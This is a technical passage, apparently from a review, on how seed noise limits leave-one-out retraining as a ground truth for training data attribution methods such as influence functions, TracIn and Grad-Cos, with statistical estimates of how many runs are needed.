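They compared two lists in three ways. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists' scores follow a straight-line relationship, and the Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. The overlap is the share of training images in one list's top tenth that are also in the other's. Two random lists would have correlations near zero and an overlap of about 10%.

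| What differs | Pearson, MNIST | Spearman, MNIST | Overlap, MNIST | Pearson, CoMNIST | Spearman, CoMNIST | Overlap, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.043 | 0.037 | 18.8% | 0.008 | 0.004 | 11.6% |
| Data order | 0.112 | 0.046 | 16.6% | 0.004 | 0.005 | 10.3% |
| Batch size | 0.147 | 0.116 | 27.4% | 0.014 | 0.016 | 13.2% |

On CoMNIST, the scores from one seed barely predict the scores from another. On MNIST, about 19 of the 100 highest-scoring images reappear with new initial weights, compared with 10 expected by chance, so a few images may have a repeatable effect. These averages are uncertain because each comes from only four seeds. Across 50 pairs of models that differed in both initial weights and data order, the Pearson correlation on MNIST was 0.238, higher than when only one of the two differed. The Spearman correlation was only 0.050, so a few very large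 scores probably account for the difference.

These correlations also allow a rough estimate of how large the effects are. Each score is the expected effect of one example plus noise. The full-data run is the same for every score in a list, so its noise moves the whole list up or down and does not affect the correlation. Only the noise of the separate retraining runs matters. Let V be the variance of the expected effects across training examples, and ν² the variance of the noise in one score. If the noise in two lists is unrelated, their correlation is

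$$r = \frac{V}{V+\nu^2}$$

The standard deviation of the expected effects is about 0.21ν on MNIST (r = 0.043) and about 0.09ν on CoMNIST (r = 0.008). Sharing a seed can only make runs more alike, so ν should be no larger than σ, the noise between runs. The expected effects therefore typically vary by at most about a fifth of σ on MNIST and a tenth of σ on CoMNIST.

The estimate is rough because it treats an average of many correlations as if it were a single correlation, and because a few bad runs can dominate a loss that is otherwise close to zero. It also counts an example's effect as noise if the effect appears with one seed but not another. K and Søgaard consider such effects real. In their view, how much an example matters depends on the state of the model when training reaches that example, and changing the seed changes that state.

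### Testing the average effect

Nguyen and colleagues measured every pairing of a training image with a test image in two small datasets. MNIST3 contains three classes of digits, with 150 training and 900 test images, which makes 135,000 pairs. The other is a sample of CIFAR-10 with 500 training and 500 test images, or 250,000 pairs. Their main network, which has two convolutional layers, classified about 97% of the MNIST3 test images correctly. On CIFAR-10 it classified 99% of the training images correctly but only 38% of the test images, so it had mostly memorised the training data.

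For each removed image, they trained ten models with it and ten without it. In one version the ten runs differed in their initial weights, and in another they started from the same weights and differed in how the images were divided into batches. They saved each model after each of the last five epochs and treated each checkpoint as a separate model, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without it. They then used a t-test to compare the average effect with the variation between models. The p-value is the probability of an average effect at least this large if removing the image made no difference, so a small p-value is evidence of a real effect. They averaged the p-values over all pairs of training and test images.

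| Network | Training data | What differs | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer CNN | MNIST3, 150 images | initial weights | 0.331 |
| Two-layer CNN | MNIST3, 150 images | batch order | 0.025 |
| Two-layer CNN | CIFAR-10, 500 images | initial weights | 0.692 |
| Two-layer CNN | CIFAR-10, 500 images | batch order | 0.487 |
| Two-layer CNN | MNIST, 60,000 images | initial weights | 0.761 |
| ViT with LoRA | MNIST3, 150 images | batch order | 0.786 |
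| ViT with LoRA | CIFAR-10, 500 images | batch order | 0.777 |

The figure for full MNIST comes from a random sample of 1,000 pairs. The last two rows are for a pre-trained vision transformer (ViT). LoRA keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them. The paper reports 0.623 elsewhere for the CIFAR-10 row that shows 0.487. One caption suggests that 0.623 leaves out the extra checkpoints, but the appendix lists it as including them.

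Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise often hides the effect of a single example, that the initial weights cause more of this noise than the batches do, and that the noise grows with the complexity of the model. The evidence about complexity is weaker than it looks. They compare a mean p-value of 0.370 for a three-layer network on MNIST3 with 0.025 for the two-layer network, but their appendix lists the 0.370 under varying initial weights, where the two-layer network had 0.331. On CIFAR-10 under varying initial weights, the two networks are almost equal, at 0.687 and 0.692. The transformer's higher figures could come from its size, but also from its architecture, its pre-training or the small number of weights it trains.

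### What the p-values can show

If removing an image has no effect and the test is valid, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average is 0.5. Real effects lower the average. An average of 0.786 therefore means that the test overestimates the uncertainty of the average effect, not that there is more noise than an average of 0.5 would indicate.

The printed formula for the test should have the opposite fault. It divides the average effect τ̄ by a standard error, the amount by which τ̄ would vary by chance if one repeated the experiment:

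$$t = \frac{\bar\tau}{\sqrt{s^2/T^2}}$$

T is 50, the number of models on each side, and s² is the variance of the differences between every model trained without the image and every model trained with it. The formula treats these T² = 2,500 differences as independent measurements. But they all come from the same 100 models, which come from only 20 training runs, and five checkpoints from the end of one run are likely to be very similar.

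If the runs with and without the image are independent, s² is about 2σ², and the printed standard error is √2·σ/50, or about 0.028σ. The correct standard error is √(2/m)·σ, where m is the number of independent models on each side. This is several times larger than the printed one, so noise alone would give small p-values.

| Independent models on each side | Correct standard error | Mean p-value from pure noise, printed formula |
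|---|---|---|
| 50 (checkpoints unrelated to each other) | 0.20σ | 0.09 |
| 10 (checkpoints of a run identical) | 0.45σ | 0.04 |

The average of 0.025 on MNIST3 is only slightly below what pure noise could give. Nguyen and colleagues take it as a sign that almost every training image affects every test image consistently, whatever the batches, but the test does not support such a strong claim. They report that the scores become more stable with more checkpoints. The formula would produce this even if the checkpoints were exact copies of one another, since going from 10 to 50 models makes the standard error five times smaller.

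Most of the published averages, however, are far above 0.09, possibly because the runs with and without an image were very similar. The two runs in a pair share their initial weights, and removing an image by setting its weight to zero leaves the batches unchanged. On MNIST3 the network trained for only about 75 steps, so the runs had little time to diverge. The formula does not account for this similarity. If removing the image changes nothing, the average effect is zero and the p-value is 1, however much the results vary between seeds.

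Pairing is a less likely explanation for full MNIST, where training took about 28,000 steps and the average was still 0.761. The calculation may also differ from the printed formula, though the paper's text is not enough to tell. If it left out the division by T², for example, pure noise from ten independent runs per side would give an average of about 0.8.

The errors therefore make the individual p-values unreliable and weaken the comparisons between settings, but they do not overturn the main finding. Counting too many measurements makes p-values too small, so it cannot explain why so many are large. A p-value of 0.69 corresponds to an average effect of about 0.4 standard errors, which is about 0.01σ with the printed standard error, or about 0.6σ if the calculation used the full standard deviation of the differences. For most pairs on CIFAR-10, the average effect in the sample was probably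 below the noise between runs. The data are less clear for MNIST3 with varying initial weights, where an average p-value of 0.331 could mean an effect above σ if the calculation used the full standard deviation.

The tests also overlap, because all the removals for one test image are compared with the same ten full-data runs. The 135,000 pairs therefore provide much less information than 135,000 independent experiments would. This may be why the mean p-values vary irregularly as the training set grows. With varying initial weights on MNIST3, the mean was 0.058 for 30 training images, 0.714 for 90 and 0.331 for 150. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the noise first rises with the size of the dataset and later falls, but a different set of ten full-data runs might give another pattern.

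### A stable estimate can be wrong

Methods that estimate an example's effect without retraining also give different answers for different seeds, because the trained model they start from depends on the seed. Scores from some of these methods vary much less than leave-one-out scores do. K and Søgaard tested several of these methods in the same way as leave-one-out retraining.

For each checkpoint saved during training, TracIn multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the gradients of the training example and the query, then adds up the results. The sum measures roughly how much training on the example would have changed the loss on the query. Grad-Cos is simpler and takes the cosine similarity of the two gradients at the end of training. Representer point selection splits the prediction on the query into contributions from the training examples, using the similarity of their activations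 in the last hidden layer. The table below gives the Pearson correlation between the scores from two models with different initial weights.

| Method | MNIST | CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 0.008 |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| TracIn | 0.782 | 0.791 |
| Representer point selection | 0.862 | 0.628 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.955 | 0.963 |

This test only measures whether a method gives similar scores across seeds, so the methods at the bottom of the table are not necessarily better. Scoring each training example by its position in the data file would give the same scores for every seed, but they would have nothing to do with the model. Similarly, two images of a zero probably have similar gradients in almost any network trained on digits. Grad-Cos may be stable because it mostly measures how alike two images are, which need not determine what would happen if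 one of them were removed from the training set.

Vary and colleagues separate the two questions by splitting an attribution method's score into an average and a noise term, in the same way as a model's output. The noise comes from the method's own randomness, including the particular trained model it starts from. An estimate is stable if this noise is small, and correct if its average matches the attribution target. Comparing the method's scores with each other cannot test whether they are correct.

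K and Søgaard tested the methods in a case where the influential training images were known. They added a small pattern, called a trigger, to 100 training images of one class and labelled them as the other class. This poisoning attack teaches the network to misclassify any image with the trigger. When the network misclassifies a test image with the trigger, the poisoned training images should get the highest scores. The researchers averaged each method's scores over 20 models, which made most of the methods more stable. All the methods found the poisoned images on MNIST, but on CoMNIST only two versions of TracIn and Grad-Cos did. Representer point selection failed on CoMNIST, although its averaged scores from two separate sets of 20 models had a correlation of 0.943. Because the 100 images act together, the experiment does not test a method's estimate for a single image.

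Nguyen and colleagues also found that Grad-Cos was much more stable than retraining. With varying initial weights on MNIST3, its mean p-value was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for leave-one-out effects. They call such a method overconfident and advise caution about estimates that are stable when the ground truth is not. This criticism is fair if the method is meant to reproduce how the effect varies between seeds. But a perfect estimate of the expected leave-one-out effect would be the same for every seed, even if the effects from individual seeds were almost pure noise, so Grad-Cos's stability is not evidence against it either.

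They also compared the average scores of the influence function, Grad-Cos and a plain gradient dot product with the average leave-one-out effects, and found no correlation for any of the three. All three methods agreed much better with the effect of one additional training step on the example, a small local change to the finished model, than with retraining. This suggests the methods measure something other than the effect of retraining. But the leave-one-out averages came from only ten runs per side and were noisy, so a low correlation with them is weak evidence that a method is wrong.

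The formula for r implies that if two lists of leave-one-out effects correlate at r, a perfect list of the expected effects would correlate with either of them at only √r. When K and Søgaard changed the initial weights, r was 0.043 on MNIST and 0.008 on CoMNIST, so √r is about 0.21 and 0.09. A researcher who checked a perfect method against one run of leave-one-out retraining would therefore find little agreement and might conclude that the method does not work.

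*f-INE* (2025) defines an example's influence as how easily a statistical test can tell apart the gradient dot products computed with and without it. This definition accounts for training randomness. But it compares gradients, so one would still have to check the results against retrained models.

### Did influence functions fail, or did the ground truth?

The best-known report that influence functions do not work in deep networks is *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, by Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020). They compared the estimated effects of removing single training examples with the effects they measured by retraining. For each of two test images per network, they used the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence. These are some of the Spearman correlations they found for the test image with the highest loss, in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on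 large weights.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, 2,600 weights | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet, 44,000 weights | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was only 0.09 for a test image with a median loss. Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates are fairly accurate for small, shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones. They suggested that the loss of a deep network is more sharply curved, which makes a linear approximation less accurate.

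The results above suggest that the measured effects may also have been too noisy to match any estimate. However, the correlations near zero in K and Søgaard's experiment come from cold starts, so they do not apply directly. Basu and colleagues used a warm start, as Koh and Liang did, and continued training without the example for 6% of the original number of steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The high correlation for the small CNN confirms that a warm start can be reliable, because by the same √r argument, an estimate can reach a correlation of 0.87 only if two repetitions of the retraining would correlate at about 0.76 or more.

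Noise also doesn't explain some of the results. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, Basu and colleagues used all the data in every step, so there was no batch order to vary, and they could compute the Hessian exactly. Continuing from the same weights should give nearly the same result each time. But the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay and only 0.508 without it, and it fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the network from 8 to 50 units. Either the estimates were poor or the network had not finished training, in which case further training changed it more than removing the example did.

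The case for noise is strongest on ImageNet. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on its 1.2 million images. For each of two test pictures, they then removed one of the 50 most influential images at a time and continued training for two epochs. The measured effects had correlations below 0.15 with the influence estimates. They also continued training for two epochs without removing anything. The loss on a picture of a kit fox fell by 0.679 from 2.634, and the loss on a picture of a gila monster rose by 0.066 from 0.081, nearly doubling. These changes probably differ from run to run. If they were the same in all 50 retraining runs, they would not affect the correlation, because adding a constant to every measured effect leaves their order unchanged. Basu and colleagues did see high variability between the measured effects, and they recommend removing groups of images instead.

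They defended the warm start by comparing it with retraining from scratch, and found small differences in the weights and similar correlations with the influence estimates. They also noted that retraining takes a lot of computation even for moderately sized networks, so the comparison is limited evidence about the large networks where the estimates failed.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and they attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition and statistical tests. The seed here determines which trained network is evaluated, and therefore how good the influence function looks, even if retraining has no noise.

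On larger networks and datasets, Epifano and colleagues also found that the correlation fell sharply as the number of weights grew. They blame the way researchers check the estimates. When they continued training an MNIST network without one example, the loss on the test image jumped up and down, which suggests that the network had left its minimum, whereas on Iris the loss settled smoothly. They also show that the Spearman correlation can be about 0.85 both when the estimated and measured effects match well apart from their scale and when they clearly do not. They conclude that the evidence does not show influence functions to be inaccurate, though they could not determine exactly where the checks fail. The evidence does not show influence functions to be accurate either.

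Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three arise because influence functions measure something other than the effect of retraining: they start from the finished weights instead of newly initialized ones, damping keeps the updated weights close to the finished ones, and the finished network has usually not reached a minimum. The other two are errors in the estimate, from replacing a curved function with a linear one and from solving the equations only approximately. For most networks, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the rest, so the estimators calculated their own quantity fairly accurately.

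Noise could still be a further cause. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) scored attribution methods by the rank correlation between their predictions and the measured outputs of networks trained on different subsets of the data. The score dropped sharply when each subset was missing only one example. A poor estimator alone would not explain the drop, and the researchers take it as a sign that the true effect of one example is hard to measure.

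Distinguishing a poor estimator from a noisy ground truth requires repeating the same removal with several seeds and checking how well the measured effects agree with each other before comparing them with an estimate. Basu and colleagues report no such check for their large networks. Later experiments use many more runs. For example, *LoRIF* (2026) tested 50 removals in a small language model with 50 seeds each, which took 2,550 training runs.

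## How many retraining runs does it take to see one example's effect?

The number of runs depends on the size of the expected leave-one-out effect, δ, compared with the noise between runs, σ. As the number of training examples, n, grows, δ usually shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, but σ may not shrink. On a large dataset, δ can be a hundred times smaller than σ, so a researcher has to average over a very large number of runs to see it.

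### Why the effect shrinks with more data

The influence function contains the factor 1/n because training minimises the average of n losses, which gives each example's loss a weight of 1/n. *Under the Influence* (2026) derives the formula from leave-one-out retraining and then drops this factor, which does not change the ranking of examples from one dataset. Scores computed without the factor are n times as large as the effects they estimate.

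A similar argument applies to deep networks. Suppose that F, the average output over seeds, changes smoothly as we lower an example's weight in the average loss. This can be true even if a tiny change can make a single run jump to a different outcome. Removing one of the n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so F changes by about 1/n times its slope.

The 1/n rule assumes that the examples one adds resemble the ones already there. To see this, we can combine the factor 1/n with the Hessian H, which is itself an average over the n examples:

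$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z) = \nabla L(q)^{\top}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2 L(z_i)\Big)^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Each new example adds its own curvature to the sum, which constrains the weights more tightly and reduces the effect of any one example. But it constrains them only in directions that affect its own loss. If a dataset contains one Welsh text and grows by a million English texts, the new texts may barely constrain the weights that matter for Welsh. The effect of the Welsh text on a Welsh query then shrinks much more slowly than 1/n.

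The rule can also fail when training is too short. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, an example with gradient g moves the weights by ηg/b each time it appears, where b is the batch size and η is the learning rate. It appears in a fraction b/n of the steps, so it moves the weights by ηg/n per step on average. Each step also undoes a fraction ηh of the displacement so far. The two balance when the displacement is g/(nh), as the influence function predicts. If h is close to zero, almost nothing undoes the displacement, and after E epochs it is about Eηg/b. So in such flat directions, a larger dataset does not reduce the effect if the number of epochs stays the same. This exception may matter little in practice. In a small network trained on UCI Concrete, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* found that only a tiny part of the query's gradient lay in flat directions.

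Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how fast one example's effect shrinks as the training set grows. For each training set size k, mostly between 100 and 1,000, they drew many random sets, trained a model on each with and without the example, and averaged the differences in test loss. For most examples, the average effect closely followed c/k^α, where c and α differ by example. The most common values of α were between 1 and 1.5, so the typical effect shrank at least as fast as 1/k.

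We would expect the average example to have an exponent above 1. If the gap between the test loss and its limit shrinks as b/k^λ, where b and λ are constants, the average contribution of one more example is the slope of that curve, bλ/k^(λ+1). With λ = 0.5, the exponent is 1.5. In logistic regression, examples near the boundary between the two classes had smaller exponents than examples far from it. Covert and colleagues suggest that when a model has plenty of data, the boundary's rough position is already set and only examples close to it improve the model further.

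These results are for the average loss of logistic regression, support vector machines and two-layer networks on 1,000 test inputs. For a single query, the effects of different examples can have opposite signs and cancel in such an average, so they may follow a different curve. Covert and colleagues also found that the same example often helped with some training sets and hurt with others. For the two-layer networks, they averaged 5,000 differences for each example and each value of k.

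### Does the noise shrink as well?

The noise between runs comes from the path that training takes, and it does not scale as 1/n. In experiments by Summers and Dinneen, two runs disagreed on a larger share of test images for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, than for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not show how σ changes with n, but a large dataset does not remove the noise.

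Within one task, more training data can reduce the variation between seeds. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) fine-tuned a pre-trained text model on different fractions of a dataset. The standard deviation of accuracy over seeds was 1.59 percentage points with 20% of the data and 0.73 with 50%, a fall almost as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. With all the data, four seeds gave accuracies between 86.8% and 86.9%. However, the first two figures come from only two seeds each, too few for a reliable standard deviation, and accuracy on 1,065 test items averages out much of the noise that a single query would have.

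### The variance of a measured effect

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so one measured effect has variance

$$\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

where ρ is again the correlation between the run with the example and the run without it. For unrelated seeds, ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ². Averaging over R runs on each side divides the variance by R, so the standard error of the measured effect is

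$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{R}}$$

If paired runs separate early in training, ρ falls towards zero and pairing saves nothing.

To turn the standard error into a number of runs, we need to decide what counts as seeing the effect. A common convention is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. At the 5% level, a researcher reports an effect if the measured average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance in 5% of experiments when there is no effect. With 80% power, a real effect of size δ passes this threshold in 80% of experiments. For that, δ must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 standard errors in total. Setting δ = 2.80 × SE and solving for R gives

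$$R \approx 15.7\,(1-\rho)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the noise between runs is σ = 0.1 and the true effect is δ = 0.001. With unrelated seeds, R is 15.7 × 100², or about 157,000 runs on each of the two datasets. With paired runs and ρ = 0.9, about 15,700 pairs are enough.

Picard's 9-layer ResNet, one of the fastest networks in these studies, trains in 30 seconds. At that speed, measuring the effect of one training example would take one graphics processor 109 days with the 314,000 independent runs, or 11 days with the 15,700 pairs. Repeating this for each of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 with independent runs would take about 15,000 years, or about 7,500 years if all the images shared one set of full-data runs.

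With only 50 runs on each side, the standard error would be 0.02, twenty times the true effect. To be significant at the 5% level, the measured effect would have to be at least 0.039 in size, or 39 times the true effect. About 44% of these significant results would have the wrong sign. A significant result from a small experiment may therefore be very weak evidence about one example's effect, especially if the experimenter tried many removals and kept the largest.

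The 80% power convention applies only to detecting an effect. Estimating its size to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 49 times as many runs, or 7.7 million on each side.

Because R depends on the square of σ/δ, it can grow quickly with the size of the dataset. If σ stays the same, doubling the data quadruples the number of runs when δ shrinks as 1/n and multiplies it by eight when δ shrinks as 1/n^1.5. If δ and σ shrink at the same rate, the number of runs does not change. The results of K and Søgaard imply that the expected effects on their 1,000 digit images were typically at most about a fifth of σ. Detecting an effect of a fifth of σ takes about 390 independent runs with the example and as many without it. With 50,000 images and the same σ, the 1/n rule would reduce the effect to 0.004σ and raise the number of runs to about 980,000 on each side.

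### How noise limits a method's score

Researchers usually remove many examples, one at a time, and check how well a method's estimates correlate with the measured effects. Noise in those measurements limits the correlation even if the method is perfect.

Let s now stand for the spread of the true effects, meaning their standard deviation across the removed examples, instead of a seed. If the researcher averages over R runs for each removal, each measured effect is the true effect plus an error with variance σ²/R. The covariance between the true and the measured effects is s², because the errors are unrelated to the true effects. The standard deviations are s and √(s² + σ²/R), so the highest correlation that a perfect method can expect is

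$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/R}}$$

The variance here is σ²/R, not 2σ²/R, because all the removals are compared with the same full-data model, whose noise does not change their ranking. That noise does change the estimated size of each effect. In the example above, a single unlucky full-data run could shift all the estimates by 0.1, a hundred times the true effect, and make nearly every training example look harmful.

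If the removal runs also share seeds with one another, their shared noise cancels in the ranking, and σ² becomes σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two removal runs with the same seed. The table gives the ceiling for s = 0.001 and σ = 0.1.

| Runs per removal | Ceiling, unrelated seeds | Ceiling, shared seeds with ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
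| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

With 50 unrelated runs per removal, the best possible correlation would be 0.07. A correlation that small would be impossible to tell from zero on a single query with only 50 removals, because the correlation between two unrelated lists of 50 numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

Vary and colleagues write the same ceiling as 1/√(1 + λ/R), where λ = σ²/s² is the ratio of noise to signal. They trace the idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who described in 1904 how measurement error weakens a correlation. They measured λ for networks trained on random subsets of the data, which differ in many examples. The median λ over queries was 3.43 for a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on QNLI and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. With one run per subset (R = 1), the ceilings would be 0.48, 0.92 and 0.85. In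 the illustration with single examples, λ is 10,000.

Vary and colleagues also show how to correct a score for seed noise without averaging over many seeds. The researcher trains each subset with R seeds, where R is at least two, and estimates σ² from the differences between seeds. Subtracting σ²/R from the variance of the measured outputs gives an estimate of s². In their experiments, two seeds per subset reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

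This correction would probably not fix a leave-one-out experiment. With 50 removals and 50 unrelated runs for each, the measured effects in the illustration have a variance of 2.01 × 10⁻⁴, of which the true effects account for 10⁻⁶. A variance estimated from 50 values is typically off by about 20%, or 4 × 10⁻⁵ here, which is forty times the variance of the true effects. The estimate of s² would often be negative, in which case the algorithm returns a score of zero.

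### Leave-one-out experiments with many seeds

Two recent experiments used enough runs to find some signal in the effects of single examples. The first comes from *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, which treats the outcome of training as a probability distribution over models. The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units for 580 steps to predict concrete strength on UCI Concrete, a dataset of about 1,000 concrete mixtures. They trained 500 models with different seeds on the full data and, for each of four examples, 500 more with that example removed, for a total of 2,500 runs. They compared the models' outputs on one query with the prediction of unrolled differentiation, which they computed exactly.

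Predicted and actual outputs were almost uncorrelated in single runs. With outputs averaged over seeds, the correlation rose towards 0.9 as the number of seeds reached the hundreds. The ceiling predicts this pattern. A correlation of 0.9 with 500 runs per removal requires a spread of true effects of at least about 0.09σ, and with that spread the ceiling for single runs is only about 0.09.

The authors conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Their poster for *Distributional Training Data Attribution* also attributes the poor leave-one-out results of influence functions to earlier studies using too few samples. The experiment supports the first claim for this small network, but only weakly, because it removed four examples. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so chance alone would give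 0.9 or more one time in twenty. The second claim requires a larger inference, because the experiment tested unrolled differentiation, not influence functions. The two methods agreed closely by the end of training in an even smaller network, but that is not evidence about the deep networks in which Basu and colleagues found poor estimates.

*LoRIF*, which proposes a more efficient way to compute influence scores for language models, tested the removal of more examples on a much larger network. The researchers took 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and chose 50 at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small, which has 124 million weights, once on all the sequences and once with each of the 50 removed individually, which gives the 2,550 runs mentioned above.

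To keep runs with the same seed similar, the researchers gave them the same initial weights and data order, turned off dropout, and used deterministic GPU operations. When they removed a sequence, they left its batch with seven sequences instead of eight and did not move any later sequence. Each run lasted only three epochs, or 384 steps. The low learning rate suggests that the runs started from pre-trained weights. If so, they probably also stayed more alike than runs trained from scratch would have.

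For each of 487 queries, the researchers averaged the measured changes in loss and the influence scores over the 50 seeds, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two across the 50 removals. The table gives the average correlation over queries for LoRIF and for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same kind.

| Method | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
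| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

Both correlations are far above the 0.07 of the illustration, so the true effects must be larger relative to the noise than they were there. If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one, a score of 0.397 requires the spread of true effects to be at least about 6% of the noise that the runs do not share. The small training set helps, because each of its 1,024 sequences is a larger share of the data.

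The result does not tell us how good the methods are. A score of 0.40 could come from a perfect method with a ceiling of 0.40, or from a mediocre one with a ceiling of 0.80. The existing runs could settle this without any further training. One splits the 50 seeds into two halves, averages the measured effects within each half and computes the correlation r between the two lists. The ceiling for all 50 seeds is then

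$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

If r were 0.2, for instance, the ceiling would be 0.58, and LoRIF would have reached about 70% of it.

The intervals also understate how much both correlations could change with new seeds or removed sequences. They come from resampling the 487 queries, which all share the same 2,550 models and 50 removed sequences. As Vary and colleagues point out, noise is correlated across queries because one training run produces the outputs for all of them. The comparison between the two methods is probably more reliable than either score, because both are compared with the same noisy measurements of the effects.

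In a smaller experiment, *RL-IF* (2026) estimated the effects of removing single pieces of training data in FrozenLake, a simple grid game for reinforcement learning, with 256 retraining runs. In this setting, a removal also changes how the model plays, and therefore the data it later learns from. The paper's own method correlated with the measured effects at 0.69 (standard error 0.04), and TracIn at 0.54 (standard error 0.17). The gap of 0.15 is smaller than TracIn's standard error, so the experiment leaves some doubt about which method is better.

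### Ways to reduce the number of runs

An experimenter can reduce the noise, increase the effect or use the runs more efficiently. Most of these choices also change what the experiment measures.

| Choice | Effect on the number of runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the runs | Multiplies it by 1 − ρ | Slower deterministic operations; no gain if the runs separate early |
| Start from pre-trained weights, or use a longer warm-up | Can raise ρ | The result holds only for that way of training |
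| Use a smaller training set | Divides it by up to the square of the reduction | The result describes a different and usually less accurate model |
| Train extra full-data models and share them among removals | Reduces it by up to about half | All the measured effects share one error |
| Remove m examples together | Divides it by up to m² | The result describes the group, not one example |

Pairing takes the least compute and does not bias the estimate of δ. The correlation ρ between paired runs is worth measuring in a pilot experiment first, because it determines whether pairing will cut the number of runs tenfold or hardly at all. Fifty pairs are enough to estimate a ρ of 0.9 to within about 0.05. To keep ρ high, removing the example should leave the other batches unchanged, as in LoRIF's design.

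Turning off sources of randomness is less straightforward. Without dropout, the model is no longer the one people would normally train. Removing data augmentation can increase the noise, and fixing the batch order while the initial weights still vary would save few runs.

Sharing the same full-data models across removals works best with unrelated seeds. If the experimenter removes K examples one at a time and trains R models for each, using about R√K full-data models minimizes the total number of runs for a given precision. For 50 removals, that is about seven times as many full-data models as models for any one removal. In the illustration, this lowers the total from 8.0 million runs to 5.1 million.

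The choice of output also matters, because measuring the margin instead of the loss makes the result less sensitive to a few bad runs. If the question is about the loss itself, however, the effect of those runs belongs in the result.

With a fixed budget, more seeds per removal mean fewer removals. Vary and colleagues show that, with simple averaging over seeds, a good number of seeds per removal grows as λ^(2/3) N^(1/3), where N is the total number of runs. For λ = 10,000 and a million runs, this gives about 46,000 seeds for each of roughly 20 removals, although the formula omits a constant factor. A correlation over 20 removals is very imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.2 for one query when the true correlation is zero. Unless the examples have unusually large effects, testing attribution methods on single examples therefore means accepting noisy effects, very few examples or an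 enormous budget.

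## Which examples have effects that stand out from the noise?

### An example's effect on itself

Some training examples have effects that are easy to see. The effect is clearest in the model's output for the training example itself, when that example is also the query. Suppose a photograph of a bird is mislabeled "truck". A network trained on the photograph can learn to answer "truck" for it, but a network trained without it will almost never give that answer, whatever its seed.

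Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, call this effect memorisation. For a training procedure A, a dataset S and an example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, they define it as

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the share of seeds for which a model h trained on all the data gives the right label, and the second is the same share when the example is left out of training. Memorisation is therefore an expected leave-one-out effect on correctness, with the sign reversed because the term without the example is subtracted. A value near 1 means the model gets the label right only if it trained on the example.

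Because leave-one-out retraining would take millions of runs, Feldman and Zhang used random subsets instead.

1. Train a model on a random 70% of the training set.
2. Repeat this 4,000 times for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 times for ImageNet.
3. For each example, separate the models that trained on it (about 70%) from those that did not (about 30%).
4. Subtract the share of correct answers in the second group from the share in the first.

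Each model is used in the estimate for every example, so fewer models are needed. On CIFAR-100, each estimate compares about 2,800 models with about 1,200, so its standard error is at most about 0.017. On ImageNet, with half as many models, it is at most about 0.024. An effect of 0.001 would be too small to detect on either dataset.

The method also estimates a slightly different quantity, the average effect of adding an example to a random 70% of the data, which can be larger than the effect of removing it from the full dataset. For instance, if the training set contains two nearly identical images, removing one from the full dataset changes little because the other remains. But about 30% of the random subsets lack the other image, and in those, adding the first has a much larger effect.

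Large values were common. About 32% of ImageNet training examples had an estimated memorisation of at least 0.3, and 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 images reached 0.25. Images with values near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

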